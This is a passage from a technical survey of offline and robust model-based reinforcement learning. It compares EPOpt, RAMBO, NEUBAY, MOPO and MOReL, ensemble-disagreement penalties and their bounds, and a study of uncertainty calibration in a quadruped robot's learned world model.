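On this task, most of the gain in mean return came from using many models instead of one. Plain averaging nearly doubled the mean, though the policy still did badly in a sizable minority of settings. Training on the worst tenth more than doubled the 10th percentile and lowered the mean by only 5%. Training on the worst twentieth lowered the mean by another 6% and hardly improved even the 5th percentile.

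In another test, the researchers kept the torso mass at 6 throughout training and varied only friction, damping and inertia. The resulting policy still coped with a broad range of masses, though not as broad as when training had varied the mass too. It is encouraging that some robustness carried over to a parameter that never changed in training, but this is a mild test of how a policy handles physical effects the simulator leaves out. Changing the mass leaves the physical laws the same and may affect the hopper's movement much as a change in friction or inertia would, whereas a wrong law of contact could cause failures unlike anything in training.

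EPOpt can also revise its distribution using data from the target system, by giving more weight to settings that predict the observed motion well. Starting from a distribution centered far from the true mass and friction, it found a good hopper policy after 11 episodes on the target. Learning from scratch without a model would have taken more than 20,000 episodes. But the target was another setting of the same simulator, so one setting matched it exactly.

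To avoid discarding nine episodes out of ten, Narayanaswami, Sudarsanam and Ravindran (2019), in *An Active Learning Framework for Efficient Robust Policy Search*, trained a simple predictor of the return for each parameter setting and ran full episodes mainly where it predicted poor results. With 24 episodes to train the predictor and 24 to train the policy, each iteration needs 48 episodes instead of 240, or 80% fewer. Their policies mostly matched EPOpt's reported performance when the torso mass varied, although one configuration with only 15 episodes for each purpose did worse on the hopper.

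### Training the model itself to be adverse

EPOpt needs a simulator with parameters to vary. In offline reinforcement learning there may be no such simulator, and many learned models may fit the dataset equally well. *RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) trains the model against the policy to find one that fits the dataset but on which the policy does poorly.

The underlying problem comes from theoretical work by Masatoshi Uehara and Wen Sun. Its uncertainty set contains every model whose predictions are close to those of the best-fitting model, on average over the dataset. Nothing limits a model's predictions for situations and actions outside the data. The goal is to find the policy with the highest return in its worst model from this set. Under the theory's assumptions, the set contains the true system with high probability, and when it does, a policy's worst-case return cannot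 exceed its true return.

RAMBO approximates this search by alternating between the two sides. It first fits the model to the data in the usual way. It then improves the policy as MBPO does, using simulated runs of two or five steps along with the real data. Next it adjusts the model to reduce the loss

λ × (the policy's value in the model) − (average log-likelihood of the recorded transitions).

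Lowering the first term makes the model predict worse outcomes for the policy, and lowering the second makes it fit the data better. The weight λ is small (0.0003 in the main experiments), so the second term dominates where recorded data exist, and the first has its main effect where data are scarce. In the windy-gap example, the model would learn to predict a harmful wind in the gap because there are few recordings there to fit, and the policy could no longer rely on an easy passage.

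To reduce the policy's value, the algorithm simulates a transition and compares its reward plus the value of the next state with the policy's expected return from the original state and action. It then changes the model to make worse-than-expected transitions more likely and better ones less likely. Ordinary policy training instead makes better-than-expected actions more likely and worse ones less likely. The model and the policy are trained with the same value function, so errors in its estimates of which states are bad can push the model toward transitions that don't lower the policy's true value.

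The researchers tested RAMBO on D4RL, a collection of datasets from simulated robots, with scores scaled so that 0 matches a random policy and 100 an expert. Across 12 locomotion datasets, RAMBO scored a total of 826, compared with 773 for the best earlier method they tested and 694 for RAMBO without adversarial training. It did less well on datasets that included expert behavior, and it did poorly in a set of mazes, where it scored a total of 67, compared with 378 for a leading method that uses no model.

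The theory does not fully cover this version of the algorithm, which fixes λ in advance and never checks that the model stays inside the uncertainty set. The researchers also chose each dataset's settings from three options by testing in the true environment. One option, which had λ = 0, did best on some datasets. When they chose by a rule that used no such tests, the locomotion total fell to 786, still slightly ahead of the earlier methods. Methods such as MOPO and MOReL serve the same purpose by lowering the reward where the model is uncertain, without changing the model's predictions.

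### The case against pessimism

Pessimism has a drawback when the data are poor. If the data don't show what an action does, some plausible model will predict disaster, and a planner that scores plans by their worst model will never try that action. Some designs let a pessimistic agent hand control to a human mentor instead. Otherwise, the policy tends to stay close to the behavior in the data, even when that behavior is bad.

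Xie, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets*, warn that a policy trained for too large an uncertainty set may do worse than necessary in every environment, while too small a set may leave out the real one. They therefore shrink the set during the episode. In one example, a robot arm has to put a peg into one of two boxes, and the nearer box accepts only small pegs. After a few movements, the robot can work out how strongly its motors respond, but it cannot learn the peg's size without trying a box. Their method narrows down the motor response from experience and uses CVaR for the uncertainty that remains. It had better worst-case performance in new environments than earlier methods that used only one of these techniques.

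In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2026, first released in December 2025), Ni, Derman and colleagues go further and remove the pessimism. They treat an ensemble as an approximate posterior, a set of models weighted by how plausible they are given the data. The policy maximizes its average return over the ensemble, but it can use its whole history of observations and rewards to adapt to whichever model best matches reality.

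One example is a choice between two slot machines over 100 plays. The first pays out half the time, and the dataset contains only plays on that machine. The ensemble's members disagree about ten times as much on the second machine as on the first. A large enough penalty for disagreement makes the policy play the first machine every time. The Bayesian policy tries the second machine briefly, then settles on whichever seems better. It loses a little if the second machine is worse and gains a lot if it is better.

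Adaptation also changes the conclusion from the opening table. Suppose the reward arrives evenly over the episode and a policy can tell after the first tenth whether plan A is performing as model 1 predicted. It could start with A and switch to B if it isn't. When model 1 is wrong, this policy earns about 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 65 = 62.5, only 2.5 less than playing B throughout. Sticking with A would earn 25 less than B. Switching works only if the trial is informative and does no lasting damage. A robot that tests whether it can survive a fall may be too damaged afterward to use the result.

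Their algorithm, NEUBAY, uses an ensemble of 100 models and keeps the same model throughout each simulated run. Kurutach and colleagues had found that keeping the same model allowed a policy to overfit to individual models. In NEUBAY it is essential, because a policy can learn to recognize a model from experience only if the model stays the same. Policies with memory can adapt in a similar way in randomized simulators.

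The simulated runs are also much longer than in most earlier work. Without pessimism, the learned value function tends to overrate actions missing from the data, but longer runs rely less on it and more on predicted rewards. The value estimate at the end of an H-step run has weight γᴴ, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, an error in that estimate keeps 95% of its weight after 5 steps but less than 8% after 256.

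NEUBAY normalizes the values inside each network to limit the errors that accumulate over such long runs. This stops predictions from growing without limit. It also ends a run when the members' disagreement exceeds the highest level found in the dataset. This cutoff retains some caution by keeping the policy from training on simulated experience far beyond that level of disagreement. On most tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the longest runs reached at least 256 steps.

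Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets and compared it with leading pessimistic methods:

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY's average score | Best pessimistic model-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Robot hand | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Maze navigation | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY set a new best mean score on 7 datasets, and 3 of those gains were statistically significant. Its average trailed that of the best pessimistic method in all four groups, although on D4RL locomotion it was well ahead of RAMBO, which averaged 68.9. These scores come from settings tuned by testing in the true environment, which is common in this field but impossible for a user who has only a dataset.

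NEUBAY's performance depended heavily on the type of data. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets, 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, and 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets that covered only a narrow range of behavior. On one of these narrow datasets, for the hopper task, it scored 54, while the best pessimistic method scored 111. An ensemble trained on narrow data may represent the real possibilities poorly, and averaging over such models gives the policy little to adapt to.

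Removing parts of the method showed that the long runs mattered most. Ending runs at a stricter limit, the 90th percentile of disagreement in the dataset, cut the D4RL locomotion average from 80.1 to 22.5 because the value function became far too optimistic. With 5 ensemble members instead of 100, the average was 65.9. Memory had a less consistent effect. A policy without it scored 75.8 on D4RL locomotion and almost nothing in the mazes, but its 66.8 on NeoRL was slightly better than the full method's score. Adaptation during the episode therefore cannot explain all of NEUBAY's success.

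The researchers also put pessimism back by subtracting a penalty for disagreement among the models from the simulated rewards. A small penalty left the D4RL locomotion average almost unchanged, while the largest reduced it to 57.4. On the hopper dataset where NEUBAY had done badly, the right penalty raised the score from 54 to 106. On the four maze tasks where NEUBAY had scored above zero, even the smallest penalty cut the average from 43.2 to 5.0. Ni and colleagues recommend NEUBAY when the policy can safely adapt while it runs, and suggest adding the penalty in safety-critical uses.

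## Penalizing plans on which the models disagree

The disagreement penalty that Ni and colleagues put back into NEUBAY belongs to a family of offline methods that penalize a policy for steps where the model may be wrong. At every simulated step, these methods subtract λu(s, a) from the reward, where u(s, a) estimates the model's error for that state and action, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains on the reduced rewards. The policy may still enter regions where the model may be inaccurate, but only when the predicted gain exceeds the penalty.

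*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) shows how large the penalty must be for the penalized score to be a conservative estimate of the real return. Its algorithm, model-based offline policy optimization, is an offline version of MBPO.

### From model error to a lower bound

Let T be the real system's transition probabilities and T̂ the learned model's, with the same reward function for both. Let V(s) be the return that the policy would earn in the real system from state s onward.

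The proof imagines a series of hybrid runs. In hybrid j, the model supplies the first j transitions and the real system supplies the rest. If Wⱼ is the policy's expected return in hybrid j, then W₀ is the true return, and Wⱼ approaches the model's return as j grows. Therefore

model return − true return = (W₁ − W₀) + (W₂ − W₁) + (W₃ − W₂) + …

The intermediate terms cancel like the sections of a folding telescope, so this step is called the telescoping lemma. It helps because neighboring hybrids differ in a single transition. The model generates everything before it and the real system everything after it, so the two returns differ only through the state that this transition leads to. The difference in real value is

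G(s, a) = (average of V(s′) if T̂ picks s′) − (average of V(s′) if T picks s′).

Adding up the differences with their discounts gives

model return − true return = γ × E[G(s₀, a₀) + γG(s₁, a₁) + γ²G(s₂, a₂) + …],

where the average is over runs in the model. The planner can simulate those runs, but it cannot compute G, because nobody knows V.

The next step replaces G with something that does not involve V. If rewards lie between 0 and r_max, V lies between 0 and r_max/(1 − γ), the return from earning the maximum reward forever. The total variation distance D between T̂ and T is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of next states. Moving a share D of the probability can change the average of V by at most D times its range, so

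|G(s, a)| ≤ D × r_max/(1 − γ).

D is also unknown, since it depends on the real system. Yu and colleagues therefore assume that the planner has an admissible error estimator, a function u(s, a) that is at least as large as D for every state and action. With λ = γr_max/(1 − γ), every policy then satisfies

true return ≥ return in the model with reward r − λu.

Under these assumptions, no policy can score higher in the penalized model than in reality, so exploitation is impossible.

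A second result limits how much true return can be lost by being cautious. Let ε(π) be the discounted sum of u along policy π's runs in the model. The policy that scores best in the penalized model has a true return at most 2λε(π) below that of any other policy π. One λε(π) is the penalty subtracted from π's return in the model, and the other covers the possibility that the model underestimates π's true return. The policy that collected the data should have a small ε, because the model was trained on that data, so the new policy should do about as well or better.

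### What the constants demand

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a maximum reward of 1, λ is 0.99/0.01 = 99. A total variation error of 0.01 then gives a penalty of 0.99 per step, almost the whole reward. A policy that earns 1 at every step has a return of 100 in the model, but the penalties total 99, so its real return is guaranteed to be at least 1.

The bound is more reasonable than it looks, because a 1% error can halve the return. Suppose the model leaves out a 1% chance, at each step, of a fall after which the robot gets no more reward. The real return is then 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50, half the 100 that the model predicts. The bound still overestimates the loss by about a factor of two, because it assumes each fall loses a future return of 100, when the real value is about 50.

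The second result is even stricter. With an error of 0.01 everywhere, ε is 1 and the possible shortfall is 198, although no return can exceed 100. Limiting the shortfall to 10 would require an average error of about 0.0005, or one misplaced transition in 2,000. All these penalties double if rewards range from −1 to 1.

Total variation also ignores how far off a prediction is. If the system and the model are both deterministic and their next states differ by a millimetre, D equals 1 and the penalty for the step is 99. For smooth value functions, Yu and colleagues offer an alternative penalty, the distance between the next states times the Lipschitz constant of V. They prefer total variation because the smoothness of V generally can't be checked in offline learning.

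In their benchmark experiments, λ ranged from 0.5 to 5 and was 1 on 8 of the 12 datasets. These figures are not directly comparable with 99, because the practical u does not measure total variation, but rewards in these tasks often exceed 1, which would push the theoretical λ even higher. The researchers treat λ as a setting to tune, larger if u underestimates the error and smaller if u overestimates it. They mostly tried values of 1 and 5 and reported whichever gave the best final performance. NEUBAY's scores relied on the same kind of tuning.

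After these changes, the guarantee no longer holds in general, because it requires the penalty λu to at least offset γG along the policy's simulated runs. A small λ may still be enough in a task where a wrong transition barely changes V, but the algorithm doesn't check this. The theorem gives a reason to make the penalty proportional to error, but its size is set by trial and error.

### The penalty MOPO uses

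Apart from the penalty, the practical algorithm largely follows MBPO, with simulated runs of one or five steps on the benchmark datasets.

For u, it takes the standard deviation that each member predicts for its own next state and uses the largest. This measures predicted noise, and the members can agree perfectly while the penalty is high. Yu and colleagues say that it "lacks theoretical guarantees" but find it accurate enough to work well. They also tested a penalty based on disagreement, the largest distance between any member's mean prediction and the average of all the means. The earlier example of a robot on a familiar floor and an unfamiliar slope shows how far apart such measures can be:

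| | Largest predicted standard deviation | Largest distance from the average prediction | Largest distance between two predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Slope | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

MOPO's standard penalty would be the same on both surfaces. It can discourage use of the slope only if the networks also predict more noise where they have little data, and their training does not ensure this.

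The ablation compared the penalties on four tasks. Two used recordings from a policy still in training. The other two used recordings of robots learning to run forward, but with the rewards changed so that the half-cheetah had to jump and the ant had to run at an angle of 30 degrees. A good policy for these two tasks has to go beyond the behavior in the recordings.

| Version | Half-cheetah | Walker | Half-cheetah jump | Ant at an angle |
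|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted standard deviation (standard) | 6,406 ± 35 | 1,916 ± 611 | 4,017 ± 144 | 2,531 ± 137 |
| Disagreement between means | 6,449 ± 115 | 1,924 ± 752 | 3,577 ± 461 | 2,256 ± 288 |
| True prediction error | 6,984 ± 148 | – | 3,819 ± 136 | – |
| No penalty | 6,409 ± 429 | 1,421 ± 359 | −981 ± 5,625 | 19 ± 49 |

On the ordinary half-cheetah data, removing the penalty made returns more variable but didn't change their average. On the ant task, the policy was useless without a penalty. The jumping result without a penalty is hard to interpret because the standard deviation is very large and plain MBPO, essentially the same method, averaged 2,971. Both uncertainty penalties helped on the two tasks that required going beyond the data, where the standard penalty did somewhat better than the disagreement penalty.

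Penalizing the true error raised the half-cheetah's return by 9% but did slightly worse than the standard penalty on jumping. The researchers could not compute the true error for the other two tasks. A perfect error estimate would therefore have added little on the tasks they could test, but a high return does not show that the standard penalty is large wherever the model is wrong.

A penalty also cannot supply missing data. When the ant had to run at 45 degrees, MOPO's average return was 2,571, below the best recorded episode's 3,169. At 60 degrees its average return was 841, about the same as the average recorded episode, and at 90 degrees its average return was negative.

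On the 12 D4RL locomotion datasets, MOPO beat MBPO on 11 and averaged 36.7 against 23.5. The exception was a hopper dataset that included expert behavior, where MOPO scored 24, MBPO 56 and imitation of the recorded actions 112. If the theory's assumptions had held and the model had been accurate on the recorded behavior, MOPO should have at least come close to the return of the policy behind the data. Its score was far below imitation's, which suggests that the theory's guarantee provides little assurance in practice.

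### MOReL's absorbing state

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, developed a method at about the same time that replaces the graded charge with a boundary:

1. Fit a model to the dataset.
2. Label a state and action "known" if the model's total variation error there is guaranteed to be at most α, and "unknown" otherwise.
3. Add a state called HALT to the model. Any unknown state and action leads to HALT, where the policy stays forever and receives a reward of −κ at each step.
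4. Search for the best policy in this altered model.

MOReL's theorem sets κ to the largest possible reward and allows both positive and negative rewards. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, a policy's score in the altered model can exceed its true return by at most 19,800α, plus a term for errors in the starting state. For α = 0.01 the first term is 198, almost the full width of the range of possible returns, which runs from −100 to 100. MOReL's bound, like MOPO's, therefore requires very accurate predictions inside the boundary.

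The altered model can also underrate a policy that would in fact do well beyond the boundary. This adds at most 200 × E[0.99ᵀ], where T here is the number of steps before the policy first does something unknown. The term is 181 if that happens after 10 steps and 1.3 if it happens after 500. Kidambi and colleagues prove that, up to logarithmic factors, no offline method can avoid a loss of this kind in the worst case.

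In practice, MOReL uses four networks with different starting weights and data orders. It labels a state-action pair unknown when the largest distance between any two networks' predictions exceeds a tuned threshold. That distance is 0.04 for the floor and 1.2 for the slope, so any threshold between those values would label the slope unknown but not the floor.

Four networks can agree and still have a large total variation error, so here too the theorem covers a different algorithm from the one used in practice. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) analyzes a variant closer to the practical algorithm. This variant defines the boundary by the largest disagreement between any two models consistent with the data. If the real system is among those models, close agreement between all of them implies a small error. But four trained networks are a tiny sample of the models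 that fit a dataset, and they may all make the same error.

When Kidambi and colleagues ran their planner without the boundary, it first reached returns comparable to some earlier model-free methods, but on the hopper, half-cheetah and walker its real performance could fall quickly after a few hundred policy updates. With the boundary, learning was stable and nearly monotonic. The policy's return in the altered model tracked the real return closely and never exceeded it by much, which is direct evidence against exploitation on these tasks.

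The result still depended on the data. On Ant, MOReL's policy achieved a return of 3,663 when the recordings came from a partly trained policy and 1,001 when they came from a random one.

### Soft and hard penalties compared

*A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (He, 2023) presents both methods as deductions from the reward. MOPO's deduction grows with uncertainty, while MOReL's jumps from zero to the maximum reward at the threshold. This description omits that HALT is permanent. With κ = 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, staying in HALT is worth −100, and the policy also loses any reward it could have earned afterward.

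Suppose a useful shortcut takes three steps, each with an estimated error of 0.6. With λ = 1, a soft penalty subtracts 1.8 from the total reward, which a good destination easily makes up for. A hard threshold of 0.5 ends the run at the first step, ruling out the shortcut. Yu and colleagues describe this flexibility as a possible advantage of their soft penalty, since a policy can take a few risky actions and return to familiar states.

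The same leniency can let a policy exploit the model. If the model's error on those three steps leads to 200 of false reward later in the run, a penalty of 1.8 is too small to offset it. HALT removes the incentive however large the false reward is. But the hard threshold doesn't penalize an error estimate of 0.49, so a policy can accumulate many errors just below the limit, each of which would reduce its reward under a soft penalty.

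It is unclear from published scores which is better. On D4RL locomotion, Kidambi and colleagues report an average of 64.4 for MOReL and 36.6 for MOPO. MOReL scored higher on all eight hopper and walker datasets, and MOPO on all four half-cheetah datasets. The methods also differ in their uncertainty measures and policy-training algorithms, so we can't attribute the gap to the absorbing state alone.

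### Cutting simulated runs short

Several methods from 2026 use a threshold to decide how long to trust a simulated run. Whether stopping a run early penalizes the plan depends on the value assigned to the point where the run stops. MOReL assigns a very low value. NEUBAY uses the learned value function's estimate, which is why a stricter cutoff hurt its performance so badly.

Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026), in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, applied MOReL's disagreement test to policies that were already trained. Before each step, their planner uses the ensemble to search for a better action than the policy's choice, while an adversary shifts each predicted state slightly to lower its value. A simulated run ends when two members' predictions differ by more than the threshold.

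They tested this on Reacher, a simulated arm, after altering its physical properties. The full method outperformed the policy it was meant to improve, but without the cutoff, the search did worse than that policy. Planning against small adversarial shifts was evidently not enough to stop the search from exploiting the model where the ensemble members disagreed.

*IPD* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a disagreement threshold to filter new training data. The method finds weak stretches in the recordings, uses a three-model ensemble to plan better ones of up to ten steps, and keeps only the parts where disagreement stays below the threshold. A policy then learns from the enlarged dataset. The method had the highest average score on 9 of 10 D4RL tasks, but each lead over the best earlier method was smaller than the new method's standard deviation. For example, it scored 81.6 ± 4.8 on one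 hopper dataset, where the best earlier score was 79.3. The researchers did not test the method without the filter, so the filter's contribution is unknown.

Other versions penalize a different kind of disagreement. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the largest difference between two members' reward predictions, summed over all the players. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that disagreement about the next state can be a poor guide to overestimated value. They end runs early when even the best predicted next state is implausible under the model, and they penalize the spread of the values computed from the members' predictions. This penalty is closer to G in the telescoping lemma, which counts an error only if it changes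 the value of the next state. However, the values come from a learned function and may themselves be wrong.

The largest measured saving comes from *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty for Efficient Offline World* (Zymla, Thiele and Pitz, 2026), which applies the cutoff while training the model itself. The network learns by predicting many steps ahead from its own earlier predictions, and the cutoff depends on disagreement among its five output heads. Runs are short early in training, when disagreement soon passes the threshold, and lengthen as the heads come to agree.

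On recordings of a simulated four-legged robot, this approach needed 72% fewer simulated steps to reach the same accuracy as training with fixed 32-step runs. Its final error over 160 steps was also lower, at 0.389 compared with 0.429. Training with fixed 8-step runs gave the lowest error over 32 steps but the highest over 160.

The benefit seems to come from starting with short runs and lengthening them. When Zymla and colleagues replayed the same sequence of run lengths without using disagreement, the model was just as accurate, although using disagreement had let them find that sequence automatically. Policies trained in the resulting model were not clearly better than those trained in the fixed-length model. In both models, a larger MOPO-style penalty narrowed the gap between the policy's return in the model and its return in the simulator that stood in for reality, but it also lowered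 the reward earned in the model.

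## How well disagreement tracks the errors that planners find

A disagreement penalty has to rank situations by the model's error, and it has to reflect the size of that error so that a planner can weigh it against the reward. MOReL's cutoff depends mainly on the ranking, because a tuned threshold can suit any scale. MOPO's lower bound also depends on the size, because a penalty that is too small leaves some of the false reward in place.

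Spearman's rank correlation measures how well disagreement ranks situations by error. It is 1 when disagreement and error put all situations in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. Coverage measures how well disagreement matches the size of the errors. It is the share of errors that fall within one predicted standard deviation, which is 68% for a calibrated estimate with normally distributed errors. An estimate can rank the errors perfectly and still get their size wrong. For example, if the disagreement at four steps is 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 and the errors are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the rank correlation is 1 and the coverage is zero.

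### Testing penalties on exploited errors

A good score on recorded data doesn't show that a penalty works where a planner will go. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ran what they describe as the first test of this. They used the half-cheetah and hopper datasets from D4RL and began with an ordinary transfer test, training an ensemble on one dataset and measuring its errors on others that different policies had collected. They then collected exploited errors as follows:

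1. Train policies inside the learned model for 500 iterations with no penalty, using four random seeds.
2. Compare each policy's return in the model with its true return, and keep the five that the model overestimated most.
3. Run those policies in the model and record the value of each penalty at every step.
4. Load each state and action from these runs into the true simulator, and compare the true next state with the model's prediction.

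Step 4 restarts from the model's own state each time, so it measures the error of a single transition. MOPO's proof also adds up single-transition errors. The table gives the rank correlation between this error and five of the penalties compared. The ensemble standard deviation is the square root of the total variance, so it includes predicted noise as well as disagreement.

| Penalty | Half-cheetah, transfer | Half-cheetah, exploited | Hopper, transfer | Hopper, exploited |
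|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Largest distance between two predictions (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Largest predicted noise (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Variance of the members' log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Divergence of one member from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

On the half-cheetah, all three useful penalties lost about 0.2 when an optimizer chose the situations, so the transfer test had made them look more reliable than they were. On the hopper, they lost almost nothing. Optimization can therefore weaken the link between a penalty and the model's error, but it doesn't always, and results on one robot don't reliably predict results on another.

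The correlation could be lower than 0.61 for the errors that a policy finds when it trains with a penalty. Lu and colleagues trained their policies without one, so training did not favor errors that the penalty would miss. A policy trained on penalized rewards gains most where the model is wrong and the penalty is small.

Lu and colleagues also found that errors come in spikes rather than simply building up over a simulated run. After a spike, the run can return to states that the model predicts well. To see whether the penalties catch these spikes, the researchers labeled the steps with the largest 10%, 5% or 1% of errors. The ensemble standard deviation was higher at a random step from the worst 1% than at a random step from the rest 93% of the time. Flagging every step above a cutoff would still raise many false alarms, because the worst steps are rare. Averaged over possible cutoffs,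 only about a quarter of the flagged steps were among the worst 1%.

The penalties detected distance from the recorded data less well than they detected model error. For the top 10% of steps, the corresponding figures were 79% for distance and 90% for model error. This is mostly an advantage because a policy can use unfamiliar situations that the model predicts well. However, low disagreement does not show that the data cover a situation.

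Adding models to the ensemble did not reliably make disagreement track error better. The best number of models depended on the robot, the dataset and the penalty, and in some settings the correlation fell as the ensemble grew. The size of some penalties also depends on the number of models. The largest distance between any two predictions never shrinks when a model is added, so a weight tuned for four models may be too large for twelve. The ensemble standard deviation changed much less, which makes its weight easier to tune.

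### The Robotic World Model's penalty

Lu and colleagues measured only correlations, which stay the same if every penalty is multiplied by ten. A more recent dispute about a walking robot concerns the size of the penalties as well as their ranking.

In *Offline Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) trained policies for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, inside a model learned from recordings. The model predicts 45 quantities, such as joint positions and speeds, 50 times a second. It is a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, and its five output heads serve as the ensemble. The penalty is the spread of the heads' mean predictions, multiplied by a weight λ.

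In a plot of a long prediction, they found that the disagreement "closely follows the trend of the prediction error", and they concluded that it can serve as a "trust metric" for training policies. They then trained policies with different weights:

| Weight λ | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | High reward in the model, but collisions or failure to walk when tested |
| 1.0 | Reward rose steadily in the model, and the policy also did well when tested |
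| 2.0 or more | The robot stood still or made small, ineffective movements |

Halving the penalty's weight changes the rewards as much as halving every disagreement. In this experiment, a twofold error in the penalty was therefore enough to turn a working policy into one that exploited the model or barely moved. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the weight may need tuning for each task. They also trained a policy on about an hour of recordings from the real robot, with no physics simulator, and ran it on the robot.

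### A good ranking with the wrong size

Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested the disagreement in the model that Li and colleagues released and in ensembles rebuilt from their papers and code. Before training, the rebuilt version reproduced the losses and gradients of the released code exactly. Ten 20-second recordings provided 20 separate stretches of 400 steps. The model received the first 32 steps of each stretch and predicted the rest from the recorded actions.

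Over the first hundred predicted steps, the length of the simulated runs in policy training, the released model's disagreement ranked its errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Part of this correlation arises because error and disagreement both tend to grow as a prediction gets longer, so even a step counter would correlate with error. But disagreement outperformed the counter at every tested length from eight steps up. On 70 shorter stretches, it also outperformed the size of the movement that the model predicts at each step, another signal that needs no extra computation.

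The figure of 0.90 comes from recorded actions of a robot walking normally. That setup is closer to Lu and colleagues' transfer test than to their test on exploited errors, and the figure may not hold for a policy that has learned to exploit the model.

The size was badly wrong. Each row below covers all the predictions up to the given step:

| Steps predicted | Average error divided by average disagreement | Coverage |
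|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 16% |
| 8 | 15.1 | 10% |
| 32 | 22.6 | 7% |
| 100 | 33.4 | 4.6% |
| 368 | 34.4 | 3.6% |
| Calibrated estimate | 0.8 | 68% |

Much of the decline after the first step comes from the way the release makes long predictions. At each step it averages the five heads' predictions and starts every head's next step from that average. Suppose the five heads predict that a robot advances 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 millimetres per step. If each head continues from its own predictions, after a hundred steps they place the robot between 800 and 1,200 millimetres from the start. If they all start each step from the average position, their predictions never differ by more than 4 millimetres. If the robot actually advances 12 millimetres per step, the average will be off by 200 millimetres after a hundred steps, but the heads will still disagree by only 4.

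When Singh let each member follow its own predictions, coverage over a hundred steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. This result counts against the claim, in a later version of Li and colleagues' paper, that uncertainty is "effectively propagated over long horizons". It doesn't settle how the penalty behaves during policy training, because Singh did not test the procedure used there, in which the released code follows one member in each simulated copy of the robot.

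The shared network also limits disagreement. The five members share 89% of their parameters, so their heads can differ only in how they use the shared layers' output. Singh therefore also trained separate networks. On held-out recordings, these reduced the ratio of error to disagreement over a hundred steps by a factor of 1.8 and raised coverage by six percentage points. However, the separate networks had 3.5 times as many parameters in total, and a comparison at equal size was too small to confirm a gain.

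Combining the two changes helped most. Three separate networks, each following its own predictions, reached 48% coverage on held-out recordings. Five networks reached 60%, but on only four stretches of data.

MOPO's penalty has to cover only the error of each transition, so coverage of 4.6% after a hundred steps is not direct evidence against it. But coverage was only 16% after one step from the true state, before errors could accumulate. Singh's own ensembles also underestimated their one-step errors, though by less. Separately trained members came closest, with a squared error 2.6 times what their spread implied, compared with 7.6 times for members that shared a network. Both figures come from only four stretches.

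Singh found a separate fault in the noise that each member predicts for itself. PETS trains this variance by maximum likelihood. The released code instead draws a random sample from the predicted distribution and minimizes its squared distance from the recorded value y. The average of that loss is

(μ − y)² + σ²,

which is smallest at σ = 0 however noisy the system is. On artificial data with known noise, the network's estimate was 22 times too small under this loss and about right under maximum likelihood. Li and colleagues had read the low predicted noise as a sign that the robot's behavior involves little randomness, but the loss would push it toward zero in any case. Their penalty doesn't use the predicted noise, so this fault leaves it untouched. MOPO's standard penalty does use it and would nearly vanish if its networks trained this way. The mistake seems to be rare. Singh examined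 ten public code repositories with the same kind of variance output, and only one offered such a loss, as an option.

Singh, a single independent researcher, studied one robot with one gait and one small dataset. Singh trained no policies, so the study doesn't show how much the wrong scale reduces return. The released model may also differ from the one behind Li and colleagues' results. Its training data are unrecorded, and the first author told Singh that the public code is several revisions away from the setup that trained it. When Zymla and colleagues tested the same released model on their own simulated recordings of an ANYmal D, it did no better than always predicting the average. Singh controlled the training of the rebuilt ensembles, which makes them a useful comparison. Their disagreement was also too small, but restoring 68% coverage over a hundred steps required multiplying it by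 about 13, compared with 31 for the released model.

### When tuning the weight can fix the scale

Singh's results are compatible with the fact that Li and colleagues' policies worked. If disagreement is too small by the same factor everywhere, a larger λ corrects it completely. Li and colleagues chose λ by how well the resulting policies performed, so their choice already compensates for a constant error in scale. They never claimed that the disagreement was calibrated.

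A single penalty weight λ cannot correct the uncertainty at every prediction length when the required factor varies with length. For the released model, restoring 68% coverage requires multiplying the uncertainty by 6.6 at one step and by 31 over a hundred steps. Multiplying λ by 6.6 would leave the hundred-step uncertainty 4.7 times too small, while using 31 would make the one-step uncertainty 4.7 times too large. Singh found that correcting each length separately did not change which runs had the larger total penalty, but the penalty's size still matters because a planner also compares it with the reward.

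When Singh fitted separate factors for each length to nine recordings and tested them on the tenth, they restored 68% coverage on the released model. But over a hundred steps, only 84% of errors fell within two standard deviations, compared with 95% for a normal distribution. An optimizer can gain most from such rare, large errors. The factors also failed to transfer from one model to another, and when models were tested on recordings they had not been trained on, the factors gave acceptable coverage in only 72 of 180 checks.

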